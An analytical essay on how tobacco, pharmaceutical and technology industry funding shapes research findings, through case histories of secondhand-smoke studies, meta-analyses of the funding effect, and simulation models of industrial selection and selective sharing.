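In 1981, Takeshi Hirayama linked husbands' smoking to lung cancer in nonsmoking Japanese wives. In 1986, the Surgeon General and the National Research Council concluded that secondhand smoke caused disease, and in 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency classified it as a human carcinogen.

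The companies reasonably objected that some of the wives in Hirayama's study might have smoked and denied it. If smokers tend to marry smokers, most of those women would have been in the group with smoking husbands, and their cancers would have made secondhand smoke look more dangerous than it was.

Three companies paid for a Japanese study to support this argument. The law firm Covington & Burling managed it and a tobacco company scientist supervised it, but the paper appeared in 1995 with an industry consultant, Peter Lee, as its only author. It acknowledged money from "several companies of the tobacco industry" but did not mention the lawyers' role. One of the Japanese investigators, E. Yano, learned of Lee's paper only in 2002, when Bero and a colleague described the affair. Yano, who had kept the original data, reported that Lee had left out results that did not support the companies'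 argument and that the full data changed the conclusion.

### The Center for Indoor Air Research

In 1988 Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR) to pay outside scientists to study indoor air. Like CTR, it chose projects in two ways. A board of scientific advisers reviewed most applications. CIAR's directors, who were tobacco executives, picked the other projects themselves and called them "special-reviewed" or "directed" studies.

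Between 1989 and 1993, CIAR awarded $11.2 million to projects its scientific advisers had reviewed and $4.0 million to projects its directors had picked. Bero reports that 70% of the peer-reviewed projects examined pollutants other than tobacco smoke, while almost two-thirds of the directors' projects concerned secondhand smoke. Most of the directors' projects measured people's exposure to smoke, not its health effects. Bero suspects that the companies wanted figures to support their claim that exposures were too low to matter.

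Six scientists funded by the Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR) testified at government hearings, and all supported the tobacco companies' position. One CIAR study concluded that good ventilation could keep air clean despite moderate smoking, and witnesses cited it before many agencies. A congressional subcommittee later found altered and fabricated data in the study.

CIAR spent over $60 million on 142 projects, 48 of them directly about secondhand smoke. Miller and Vijayaraghavan (2022), in *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing*, looked at the 14 that dealt only with smoke in the home and judged 13 favourable to the companies and one neutral. Their test was rather broad, since they counted a study as favourable if it blamed asthma on household allergens, which do cause asthma in some people. CIAR closed in 1999 under the companies' settlement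 with the American states.

### The 16 Cities Study

The best-documented of the directors' projects began with a 1991 plan by the Tobacco Institute's executives to oppose smoking rules from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces. One of the research projects in the plan was to develop data showing that exposures at work were "too low to support the notion of a significant risk".

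Such a study would fill a gap. In 1988, a consultant had told OSHA that the research on secondhand smoke came from homes and that someone should fit workers with personal monitors to measure what they breathed, but OSHA did not do it.

In mid-1992 Michael Ogden, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, proposed a national survey of this kind to CIAR, for the industry to use against the expected rule. CIAR's directors approved about $1.2 million in February 1993 and divided the work among three contractors:

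| Contractor | Payment | Work |
|---|---|---|
| R.J. Reynolds | $360,000 | Air pumps, field work, laboratory analysis |
| Bellomy Research, a marketing firm that Reynolds often used | $480,000 | Recruiting the participants |
| Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory | $350,000 | Quality control, interpretation, writing the reports |

The participants were non-smokers. Each wore one air pump at work and another for the rest of the 24 hours, and kept a diary of how many cigarettes people were smoking within 100 feet. The researchers planned four equal groups: people exposed to smoke at home and at work, only at home, only at work, or in neither place.

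Recruitment went badly. After 12 cities, 57% of the participants had no smoking at home or at work, and only 11% had smoking in both places. In December 1993, Roger Jenkins, the Oak Ridge chemist who presented the study to the public, complained to CIAR that this would limit the study's conclusions. He suggested adding four cities, and the directors paid another $440,000. The final sample was 1,564 people. Jenkins seems to have behaved here as a contractor should.

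OSHA proposed its rule in April 1994, and Jenkins testified at its hearing the following January. Charles Green, who ran Reynolds's part of the study, recommended that a team of scientists go over the testimony with Jenkins, and CIAR's directors considered his recommendation after the hearing. The team recommended changes in how he presented the data, and he made all of them in his later comments to OSHA.

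The study's main finding, published in a journal in 1996, was that exposures in homes with unrestricted smoking were two to four times as high as in workplaces that allowed smoking. The paper acknowledged the Reynolds scientists for their laboratory and field work but did not name them as authors or disclose how much of the study they had designed. Green explained in an internal memo that Ogden had not been made an author "because of the political beliefs of some sponsors".

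#### What counted as a smoking workplace

*The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* accepts the measurements but disputes how Jenkins used them. His "smoking workplaces" included offices that confined smoking to designated areas, and some where the participant saw nobody smoke all day. According to the data he gave OSHA, more than 68% of those workplaces restricted smoking. The median nicotine level in the restricted ones was 0.088 micrograms per cubic metre of air. Where people could smoke anywhere, it was 0.575, or 6.5 times as much.

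Combining workplaces with and without smoking restrictions roughly halved the average. Using only those without restrictions would shrink the gap between home and work from a factor of two to four to a factor of about one to two. But only about 10% of the participants worked in such places, so the study was not well suited to measuring exposure there.

The comparison between home and work was also the wrong one for OSHA, which could do nothing about homes. OSHA needed to know how much a worker's total exposure would fall if the workplace became smoke-free, and the study's data could show this. Among people who lived with smokers, those who also worked around smoke had twice the total exposure over 24 hours of those who didn't. Among people from smoke-free homes, those who worked around smoke had more than ten times the exposure of those who didn't. Smoke-free workplaces would therefore have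 halved the total exposure of people who worked around smoke and lived with smokers, and almost eliminated it for those who only worked around smoke.

This is compatible with Jenkins's finding that most people got more smoke at home. The participants spent eight hours a day at work and 16 elsewhere, so someone who breathed equally smoky air in both places would get two-thirds of their smoke outside work. OSHA had assumed that exposures at work were at least as high as at home, and the study gave it a fair reason to reconsider. But a legislator who heard only that homes were worse would probably have concluded that a workplace ban would achieve little.

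At the hearing, Matt Myers, who represented public health groups, asked why Jenkins had left out the diaries. Jenkins replied that the participants had recorded the cigarettes themselves and that he doubted the value of their reports. In 1999 he co-authored a paper that used the same diaries and concluded that the number of cigarettes smoked nearby did affect exposure. Later, long after OSHA had stopped taking evidence, he and his colleagues also reported that smoke-free workplaces removed most of non-smokers' exposure.

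In 1997 the companies wanted Jenkins to testify against flight attendants who were suing over smoke in aircraft cabins. He told the judge, Robert Kaye, how much of the study Reynolds had designed and carried out. Kaye doubted that the study was reliable, so he barred Jenkins from testifying about it. OSHA withdrew its proposed rule in 2001. The study served the companies' campaign against the rule, but it is hard to say how much it contributed to the withdrawal.

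### The cancer agency's study

In Europe, Philip Morris was more worried about research it did not control. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, began a study of secondhand smoke and lung cancer in 1988. The Independent reports that Philip Morris coordinated six manufacturers against the study. The company's aims, listed in a 1993 memo, included delaying the study, affecting the wording of its conclusions and counteracting its influence on governments. In 1994 it planned to spend $2 million on the campaign and up to $4 million on research, compared with the $2 million that the IARC study cost over ten years.

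The IARC study, published in October 1998, found that non-smokers married to smokers had a 16% higher risk of lung cancer. The increase was in line with earlier research, but the study was too small for it to be statistically significant. The data were compatible with anything from a 45% increase in risk to a slight decrease.

Six months earlier, British American Tobacco had leaked a story to The Sunday Telegraph that the results were "consistent with there being no additional risk" and could even mean that the smoke was protective. This was true of the bottom of the range, but the newspaper apparently did not learn about the best single estimate, a 16% increase in risk. A story about a 45% increase, based on the top of the range, would have been equally misleading. IARC called the interpretation false and misleading, but other newspapers repeated it.

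### Enstrom and Kabat

The companies planned the 16 Cities Study for a political purpose and kept much of their role secret. It is harder to judge a paper that James Enstrom of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Geoffrey Kabat published in the British Medical Journal in May 2003.

In 1959 the American Cancer Society enrolled about 118,000 Californians in a long-term study of cancer. Enstrom followed them until 1998. Among those who had never smoked, he and Kabat compared people married to smokers with people married to never-smokers. They found no statistically significant difference in deaths from lung cancer or heart disease, and concluded that the association between secondhand smoke and these diseases "may be considerably weaker than generally believed". Reviews of the whole literature have found a 20–30% increase in risk for both diseases.

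A California research programme financed by cigarette taxes had paid for the early follow-up. It then refused to renew the grant because its reviewers thought the application lacked merit. The programme's budget fell by 85% that year. CIAR's directors gave Enstrom $525,000 to finish the work. The paper disclosed all three funding sources and said that Enstrom had taken tobacco money because he could not get equivalent funds elsewhere.

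The disclosure met the journal's rules, but industry documents give much more detail about Enstrom's ties to the industry. He first applied to CTR in 1975, CTR funded him from 1992, and he worked for a law firm on behalf of Reynolds and Philip Morris. In a 1997 letter, he told Philip Morris that he needed a substantial commitment from it to "effectively compete against the large mountain" of existing data and opinion. Philip Morris gave him $150,000. The letter reads like an advocate's, but a scientist who sincerely thought the existing evidence and opinion were wrong might also have written it.

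Industry reviewers criticised his plan for the California study. INBIFO's reviewers had called an earlier version vague and said it lacked a hypothesis. An unsigned industry critique of the final version objected that it treated living with a smoker as the same as being exposed to smoke. CIAR's directors approved the plan, with modifications, in November 1997.

The American Cancer Society made the same objection in 2003, arguing that smoke was so common in 1959 that virtually everyone breathed it, whether or not their spouse smoked. If so, the study had no properly unexposed group. If secondhand smoke raises a risk by 25%, and half of the "unexposed" people breathe as much of it as the exposed, the average risk in the comparison group will be 12.5% above normal. The researchers will then find a difference of about 11% (1.25 divided by 1.125) instead of 25%. A study of modest size can easily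 fail to distinguish an 11% difference from chance.

#### Enstrom's reply

In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, Enstrom (2007) answered the society point by point. He had surveyed surviving participants in 1999. Among people who had never smoked and whose 1959 spouses had never smoked, 43.5% of the men and 61.7% of the women reported no regular exposure to other people's smoke. These figures disprove the claim that virtually everyone was exposed. They also mean that more than half of the men and over a third of the women in his comparison group did not report being free of regular exposure. This is close to the situation in the example above.

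He pointed out that other researchers also use a spouse's smoking to measure exposure, so the objection would apply to their studies too. It does, but misclassifying who was exposed tends to hide an effect, so if a study still finds harm, the effect is probably real and may be larger than the study's estimate.

Some of his other points are stronger. The society's previous head of epidemiology worked with him until 2001 and co-authored the first version of the paper, so it is hard to believe that the society had always thought the data useless for this purpose. His critics held a press conference before the full paper was available. By his account, only about 3% of the more than 150 responses on the journal's website referred to the data, and none identified an error. The journal's editor, Richard Smith, continued to defend publication and wrote that "it would be antiscience to suppress systematically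 one source of research".

Enstrom also said that the industry had no role in conducting, writing or publishing the study. Nobody seems to have shown otherwise, although company scientists had met him beforehand and apparently encouraged him to work with Kabat. The remaining objection is to CIAR's reasons for choosing the project. Its directors knew that Enstrom's recent work had cast doubt on the dangers of secondhand smoke, and someone on their own side had warned them about the method. They could reasonably expect a weak result without asking him to change anything.

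### Measuring the funding effect

Researchers need more than one paper to tell whether such choices shift a whole literature. They collect many studies of one subject, group them by who paid, and compare the groups' conclusions.

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of secondhand smoke to see what predicted whether a review found it harmless. Reviews by authors affiliated with the tobacco industry had 88.4 times the odds of reaching that conclusion, according to Bero. A review's quality, peer-review status, publication date and the diseases it covered did not predict its conclusion.

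An odds ratio of 88.4 means that the odds are 88.4 times as high, not that the outcome is 88 times as likely. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If one in ten independent reviews found no harm, the odds would be 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 88.4 gives odds of nearly 10 to 1, or 91%. Industry-affiliated authors would have found no harm about nine times as often. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5, but even the lower bound is large.

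One would expect a gap like this in reviews, because reviewers collect no data and decide which studies to include and how much weight to give each, which leaves plenty of room for opinion.

#### E-cigarettes and newer nicotine products

The gap between the findings of industry-linked studies and others is just as wide in laboratory research on e-cigarettes, even though laboratory results should be harder to sway. A 2019 analysis covered 94 studies that examined the contents of e-cigarette fluid or vapour, or tested them on cells. Two assessors judged each abstract without knowing who had written it. Of the studies without a conflict of interest, 95.1% reported something potentially harmful, compared with 39.4% of those with an industry-related conflict and 7.7% of those with ties to tobacco companies.

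Part of this may come from researchers asking different questions. A company scientist usually wants to know whether vapour is less toxic than cigarette smoke, while a public health researcher may ask whether it contains anything toxic at all. Tests of the same vapour could correctly give a reassuring answer to the first question and a worrying answer to the second.

*Conflict of interest in research on novel tobacco and nicotine products* (2026), a conference abstract, extends the comparison to heated tobacco and nicotine pouches. Its Italian, British and Dutch researchers examined 867 articles published from June to December 2024. Only 57 had a tobacco or nicotine industry conflict, and over half of those did not declare it in the conflict of interest statement. Of the 57, 37 favoured the products (64.9%), compared with 70 of the other 810 (8.6%), an odds ratio of 19.6. The researchers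 classified each abstract as for, neutral or against, so they measured the authors' stance, which depends on more than the results.

Ties to drug companies are also associated with results favourable to vaping, but less strongly than tobacco ties are. *The fallacy of science is science* reports that the odds of a favourable result were 2.87 times as high as usual for scientists with drug company ties and 29.95 times as high for those with tobacco ties. *Conflicts of interest in research on electronic cigarettes*, which covers 404 publications up to August 2014, also found more favourable conclusions among authors with conflicts, most of which involved drug companies. Drug company money can hardly have bought this result, because the companies sell nicotine patches and other quitting aids that compete with e-cigarettes. Perhaps they tend to fund doctors who treat smokers, and such doctors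 are more willing to try anything that might help. If so, some of the much larger tobacco figure could also reflect the kind of scientist who takes the money.

#### Smaller effects in other fields

The largest body of evidence concerns drugs and medical devices. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that each compared company-funded studies with others. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

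Company-funded studies found the product effective 1.27 times as often as other studies and reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. If half of the other studies found the product effective, for example, about 64% of the company-funded ones would. Only four papers had usable data on harmful side effects, and the result was too uncertain to show a difference in either direction.

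Cochrane also found that the companies' trials were no worse run than others on most standard measures, and were more likely to have properly concealed from patients and doctors who was getting which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often. A reader who looked only for badly run trials would therefore have missed whatever was producing the favourable results.

Research on environmental and workplace hazards shows a modest gap too. Lab Manager's *Public Health Researchers Paid by Industry or Military* describes an analysis of 373 studies from 2012 on whether consumer and agricultural products harm people's health. About 20% of the 64 studies with a declared financial conflict found no risk, compared with 13.5% of the others. That is about 13 studies; at the others' rate, it would have been about nine. About half of the 64 found a risk.

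Nutrition research includes a large difference by funding source, but it is based on very few reviews. In *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, three of four reviews funded by the sweetener industry had favourable results on artificially sweetened drinks and body weight, compared with one of 23 reviews without industry funding. The favourable share was about 17 times as high among the industry-funded reviews, but it would have been less than 6 times as high if two of the three favourable reviews had come out differently.

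The tobacco figures are much higher than the drug figures, but the two are not strictly comparable. Drug trials measure agreed outcomes, and regulators inspect many of the trials, while most of the tobacco analyses count opinions or the mere presence of a toxic substance. Comparing the odds ratio of 88 for tobacco with the risk ratio of 1.27 for drugs therefore doesn't show how much more tobacco money biases research.

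### What the ratios leave unexplained

At least four things could produce any of these gaps. Someone might have changed the results to please the funder. The funder might have picked scientists who already agreed with it, or questions likely to produce answers it wanted. Or unfavorable results might have gone unpublished.

The ratio doesn't show whether funding changed the trials' results or only which trials were published. Suppose a company funds 100 honest trials, half of which favour its drug, and leaves 20 of the 50 unfavourable ones unpublished. Readers see 50 favourable trials out of 80, or 62.5%, compared with 50% in independent research. The ratio is 1.25, almost exactly what Cochrane found for effectiveness.

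Some favourable results in industry-funded drug trials probably have an innocent explanation, because companies usually pay for large trials of drugs they have reason to think will work. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the company's product in 92% of trials funded by industry alone, but also in 80% of those with mixed funding.

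Different data would test each explanation:

| Possible explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Somebody changed the results | The raw data, the original plan and the drafts, checked by an outsider |
| The funder picked sympathetic scientists | The same scientists' findings before and after funding, and the applications the funder refused |
| The funder picked convenient questions | Studies of exactly the same question with different funders |
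| Unwelcome results stayed unpublished | A list of every study made before it began, matched against what appeared |

#### The same drugs under different funders

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), by the economist Tamar Oostrom, comes closest to separating these. It examines trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics in which different funders tested the same drugs against each other. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone paid for, but in only one of the three with other funders.

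Across the whole collection, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer was involved in the trial. Oostrom found that companies tended to test better drugs and to choose weaker rivals for comparison, but neither habit can explain this gap, because the drugs being compared were the same.

She then added trials that had never appeared in journals, and most of the gap disappeared. The length of the trials, the doses and the patients' characteristics explained little of it. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Other practices changed in the same years, so registration may not explain all of the drop, but the pattern strongly suggests that unpublished results were the main cause. This would explain why Cochrane's quality checks found so little, since assessors can only check trials they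 can read.

Direct tampering seems to be less common in registered drug trials, or at least better hidden. If researchers were adjusting disappointing results to make them statistically significant, one would expect a suspicious number to be only barely significant. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani looked for such a cluster in the main US trial registry and did not find one, as they report in *P-hacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results*.

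A company can also publish a trial but leave out part of what it measured. *New image, same tactics* cites an independent review of trials funded by the e-cigarette maker Juul. The trial researchers had reported or properly declared only 46% of the outcomes they had said in advance they would measure.

#### What is missing for tobacco

Nobody has done an analysis like Oostrom's for secondhand smoke, and it might not be possible. No register of such studies existed in the 1980s and 1990s, and independent scientists rarely repeated the companies' studies exactly.

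The tobacco companies argued that journals preferred positive findings, so studies that found no harm from secondhand smoke went unpublished and reviewers overestimated the danger. Bero and a colleague interviewed researchers in the field and found that results without statistical significance took about two years longer to appear. About 20% of the published peer-reviewed articles had such results. Bero considers the companies' argument refuted, which goes a bit far. Journals do print these studies, but we can't tell from these figures how many were never published.

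Reviewers can at least test whether company-funded studies change their conclusions. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, a Cochrane review, marks each study funded by the tobacco or vaping industry and repeats the calculations without it. This protects the review from bias in the industry-funded studies it identifies, but not from the absence of studies that companies never released.

The industry documents are unusually useful for studying how scientists were selected, because they include applications as well as grants. Enstrom, for example, asked CTR for money in 1975 and 1978, and there is no record that it agreed. In 1979 he published a review suggesting that secondhand smoke might be contributing to rising lung cancer in non-smokers, which worried the companies. When he applied to CIAR in 1996, he told its director that his recent research had raised "serious questions" about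 the evidence against secondhand smoke. One such history proves little, but researchers could compare hundreds of applicants this way, including those the companies rejected.

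## What a funded scientist gains and loses by reporting bad news

A scientist who finds that a funder's product is harmful has to decide what to do with the finding, often with staff to pay and funding due for renewal. The scientist has options besides publishing the result or hiding it.

### What to do with an unwelcome result

| Choice | Possible gains | Possible costs |
|---|---|---|
| Publish it | Priority over other scientists, reputation, a clear conscience | The next grant, and the staff and equipment it would have paid for |
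| Soften it | A publication that keeps the funder's goodwill | Credibility, if someone compares the wording with the data |
| Delay it | Time to check the work, perhaps a renewal in the meantime | Priority, if another laboratory publishes first |
| Repeat the study | A firmer result, or an honest reason to withdraw it | Time and money, which the funder may refuse to provide |
| Stay silent | Continued funding | Priority, peace of mind, and reputation if the truth emerges |
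| Leave | A clear conscience and a fresh start | Salary, laboratory and usually the data |
| Leak it | A chance that the public learns the result soon | The job, and possibly a lawsuit |

What a scientist loses depends heavily on who owns the result. A university scientist with a grant and the right to publish may lose the next grant, but the funder usually cannot legally stop the paper. An employee has much less protection. DeNoble lost his laboratory and data within about a week, and two years later Philip Morris could still threaten him with legal action.

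The losses also tend to come before the gains. Funding may be up for renewal within a year, while a reputation grows slowly and a company can keep its secrets for decades. DeNoble testified to Congress ten years after Philip Morris closed his laboratory, and by then Canadian researchers had done similar work.

Softening, delaying and repeating can all be legitimate, because careful scientists hedge their conclusions and check surprising results. This becomes a problem when they do so only for results the funder dislikes. Suppose a product is harmful and a good study has an 80% chance of detecting the harm. A scientist who runs one study and reports it will wrongly report no harm 20% of the time. A scientist who repeats the study only after finding harm, and reports only the second result, will wrongly report no harm 36% of the time (20%, plus 20% of the remaining 80%). Reporting both results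 would remove the problem.

Recent leaks come mostly from technology companies, whose scientists typically sign non-disclosure agreements and need permission to publish. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how Frances Haugen released Meta's internal research on Instagram and teenagers' mental health. Four other Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their allegation that the company hid risks to children. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google after refusing to withdraw a paper on problems with large language models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think such leaks indicate a much larger volume of suppressed research. That is plausible, but leaks are a poor basis for estimating the volume.

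### What candour costs: an illustration

In an invented example, a company gives a scientist $900,000 over three years. The chance that it renews the grant for the same amount is 80% if the results are favourable and 20% if they are unfavourable. The scientist's expected further funding is therefore $720,000 after good news and $180,000 after bad news, a difference of $540,000.

Other funders and guaranteed terms change the sum:

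| Situation | Expected funding after a favourable result | After an unfavourable result | Cost of candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other funder | $720,000 | $180,000 | $540,000 |
| A 50% chance of replacing a lost grant elsewhere | $810,000 | $540,000 | $270,000 |
| The first year of the next term guaranteed | $780,000 | $420,000 | $360,000 |
| The whole next term guaranteed | $900,000 | $900,000 | $0 |

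The last row slightly overstates the benefit of a guarantee, which only postpones the funder's decision. The funder may still resent the result three years later, but by then the paper is in print and the scientist has had that time to find another funder.

A scientist who hopes to be funded for many terms has more to lose. If the chance of renewal is 80% each time, someone who always reports good news can expect four more terms on average. A single unfavourable result reduces this to one, even if every later result is favourable, for an average loss of three terms, or $2.7 million.

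Losing the grant ends a project for a professor with a secure salary, but it also puts any technician whose wages come from the grant out of work. The professor, who would still be paid, may soften a paper mainly to protect the technician.

Even before there are any results to report, generous funding gives a scientist more to lose by reporting bad ones. According to Salon, DeNoble told Philip Morris that he would need a 40% raise and $700,000 for his laboratory. The company offered to double his salary and let him spend $2 million in the first year. He had no students to teach and no grants to apply for. Few universities could have offered a 29-year-old psychologist anything comparable if he lost the job.

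The calculation also leaves out the risk that a scientist who hides a harm will be caught. If exposure would cost the scientist $3 million in later funding, reporting the harm is the better financial choice when the chance of exposure is above 18% ($540,000 divided by $3 million). In the early 1980s, a tobacco scientist could reasonably have thought the chance was much lower, because nobody expected courts to open millions of pages of company files.

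The clearest case of a scientist who kept a result private is Ragnar Rylander, who held professorships in Gothenburg and Geneva and summarised INBIFO's reports for Philip Morris. *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society* reports that Philip Morris paid him $150,000 a year in fees and other compensation from the 1980s. The public learned of the sidestream smoke results about twenty years after he reported them to the company, and by then he had lost a libel case over his industry links.

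Scientists don't know how likely their grants are to be renewed, so they act on guesses. A funder can discourage bad news without threatening anyone if its other grantees have noticed whose grants were not renewed.

### Bias without a decision to mislead

Money can also affect what scientists think they found. The calculations above leave this out, because they cover only scientists who know what they found and are deciding whether to report it.

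In the 1990s the American researchers Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same file on a lawsuit over a road accident, with one student representing the injured person and the other the defendant. Before bargaining, each student privately guessed what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. Those representing the injured person still guessed considerably higher than their opponents. The gap was smaller when students learned which side they were on only after reading the file, which suggests that knowing their side beforehand changed how they read the evidence.

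Students role-playing a lawsuit are very different from toxicologists, and most laboratory measurements leave less room for opinion than guessing what a judge will decide. But some scientific questions still require a lot of judgement. Homburger and CTR disagreed over whether the growths in his hamsters were early cancers, and a pathologist who needed CTR's money might sincerely have agreed with CTR.

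Researchers also have discretion over statistical thresholds. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare two studies of Meta's platforms. In a study of benefits to users' well-being, Meta's researchers counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one so large less than 10% of the time. A later collaboration examined possible political effects and found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who stayed off the platform. The probability of such a result by chance was 1.5%, but it rose to 7.6% after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. They reported no significant effect because they used the conventional limit of 5%, but the result would have been significant under the 10% limit used in the well-being study.

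Each choice is defensible. Researchers who test many outcomes should correct for the number of tests, because otherwise some results will look significant by chance. A reader can see that the standard was easier to meet for benefits than for harms, but not what the researchers intended, which they may not have known themselves.

### How a field of honest scientists becomes biased

Suppose next that none of the scientists is biased, even unconsciously. A company funds 100 of them to study a harmful product. Half use insensitive methods, which miss the harm 80% of the time, and half use sensitive methods, which miss it 20% of the time. All report exactly what they find, and the company renews funding only for those who report no harm.

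| | Insensitive scientists | Sensitive scientists | Insensitive share | Share of next studies that report no harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| After one round | 40 | 10 | 80% | 68% |
| After two rounds | 32 | 2 | 94% | 76% |

After two rounds, about three-quarters of the funded studies would find no harm in a harmful product, and every author could truthfully say that the company never asked for anything.

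A less strict funder produces the same drift more slowly. If it renews 80% of grants after good news and 20% after bad, as in the grant example, the insensitive share rises to 68% after one round and 82% after two. If a funder drops everyone who reports harm but fills each empty place at random from the original mix, the share settles at 80%.

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, call this process industrial selection. Their main example is drugs for irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to test them. Bernard Lown and others around Harvard wanted to know whether patients lived longer. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the irregular beats became rarer, which can be seen within days or weeks and costs far less to test. Drug companies funded the second kind of study. The scientists they funded published many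 papers, wrote textbooks, organised conferences and advised regulators, and their method became the standard one.

In 1989 a large trial reported that patients on two of the drugs died at a higher rate than those on a placebo. *Cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)*, a review of the findings, gives death rates at ten months of 7.7% on the drugs and 3% on the placebo. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

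Morganroth recommended much the same methods before and after companies paid him, so the money does not seem to have changed his mind. Winkle changed his mind after he found that the drugs might have deadly side effects. He began to test them more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts. Several industry-funded scientists also helped lead the trial that exposed the danger, which is hard to explain if the companies had simply bought them.

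Cheap, quick studies would probably have been popular without company funding, since universities and public funders also like to save money. The case therefore doesn't show that this funding alone made the method dominant.

#### The model

Holman and Bruner used a computer simulation to test whether selection alone could bias a field. Each simulated community has 20 researchers who compare two options, one that succeeds 50% of the time and another that succeeds 45% of the time. In the heart example, the better option is to give no drug.

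In each round, the researchers try whichever option they think is better, share the outcomes with colleagues, and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Their methods differ, and some overstate the drug's success while others understate it. The company gives extra resources to researchers whose methods overstate it by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points. Those researchers can then run more trials, which gives their results more weight. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the newcomer copies the methods of an existing member, most likely a productive one.

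Even modest company funding made the community noticeably less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding strengthened this effect. When all the researchers used the same methods, funding had no such effect because the company had nobody to favour. Industrial selection therefore depends on disagreement about methods, which was also common in the early study of smoking.

The simulated researchers cannot be corrupt, because funding doesn't affect their beliefs or which option they test. The model is therefore good evidence that selection alone can bias a field, but it doesn't show how much of the bias in an actual field came from selection.

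Adding a public funder can make things worse. When a simulated public agency supported the most productive researchers, it often chose those who were productive because of company money, so they received both company and public funding. The community did much better when the agency ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity. In practice this would mean disregarding sound published work, and Holman and Bruner expect scientists to object.

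Philip Morris was preparing a grant programme around 2001. Outside scientists would review the applications and the company would not control publication, but it would keep "final approval" of the awards, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*. A scientist with such a grant could have published any finding, but would still have depended on the company's approval to get the grant.

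### How true results can mislead

A company can also influence the public without funding anyone, by choosing which existing studies to publicise. TIRC did this with the booklet it sent to doctors in 1954. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models what happens when someone does it systematically.

Their simulated scientists test a new treatment that succeeds slightly more often than the old one, which works 50% of the time. Policy makers run no tests and start out sceptical of the new treatment. They hear from some of the scientists and update by Bayes' rule. A "propagandist" sees every study and forwards to the policy makers only those in which the new treatment happened to do badly. All the studies are honest, and the propagandist does not alter them.

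Suppose that in one round, 20 scientists each give the new treatment to ten patients, and its true success rate is 55%. By chance, fewer than five patients will recover in about 26% of such studies, so about five of the 20 will make the new treatment look worse than the old one. A health minister starts out 25% confident that the new treatment is better and hears directly from ten of the scientists. If their results are average, the minister's confidence rises to about 71%. If the propagandist then sends the five misleading studies, it falls to about 11%. The minister has seen only true results and reasoned correctly about each one, but ends up less confident in the better treatment than at the start.

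The minister mistakenly treats the propagandist's studies as a fair sample. The minister may also count some of them twice, having already heard about them. Weatherall and colleagues reran the model without double-counting and found a similar but weaker effect.

Larger studies are much less likely to mislead. With 100 patients instead of ten, a study would point the wrong way about 13% of the time, and with 1,000 patients less than 0.1%. In the simulations, propagandists had few misleading results to use when studies were large or the new treatment was much better. Listening to more scientists also protected policy makers. But adding scientists to the field did not help a policy maker who still listened to only a few of them, and often made matters worse, because it gave the propagandist more misleading studies to choose from.

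Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist run studies and publish only the convenient ones. The best strategy was to make each study as small as possible. One study of 1,000 patients would almost certainly favour the new treatment, but the propagandist could instead run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the 450 or so in which the treatment failed.

Selective sharing was often more effective than this, because other people pay for the studies and the company's name is not on them. It also works well with industrial selection, since a company that has helped favourable methods spread will find more favourable studies to share. Weatherall and colleagues give the example of Wilhelm Hueper, whose work TIRC supported. He showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer, and cigarette makers could use this to draw attention to causes other than smoking.

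A well-meaning journalist can have the same effect, though a milder one. In another simulation, a reporter presented one study for each side in every round. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than if the reporter had passed on everything.

The simulated policy makers are rather gullible. A real official who knows that a letter comes from a cigarette company will probably discount it, and Weatherall and colleagues accept that allowing for this could help. They argue that the model, combined with the historical record, gives strong reason to think such tactics delayed regulation. The model makes that more credible, but political donations and the popularity of smoking could also have caused much of the delay.

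### Why people don't read silence as bad news

Economists have an argument that hiding bad results should be pointless. Suppose everyone knows that each company has measured the risk of its product on a scale from 0 to 100, with all values equally likely. If every company stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, 50. Companies with risks below 50 would then gain by publishing. Once they had, buyers would assume that the silent ones averaged 75, so companies between 50 and 75 would publish too. This continues until only the company with the most dangerous product is silent, and buyers can infer its risk from its silence.

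This process is called unraveling, and *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises why it sometimes stops early. One reason is that disclosure is costly. Another is that outsiders aren't sure whether the company knows anything, so a company with bad news looks just like one with no news.

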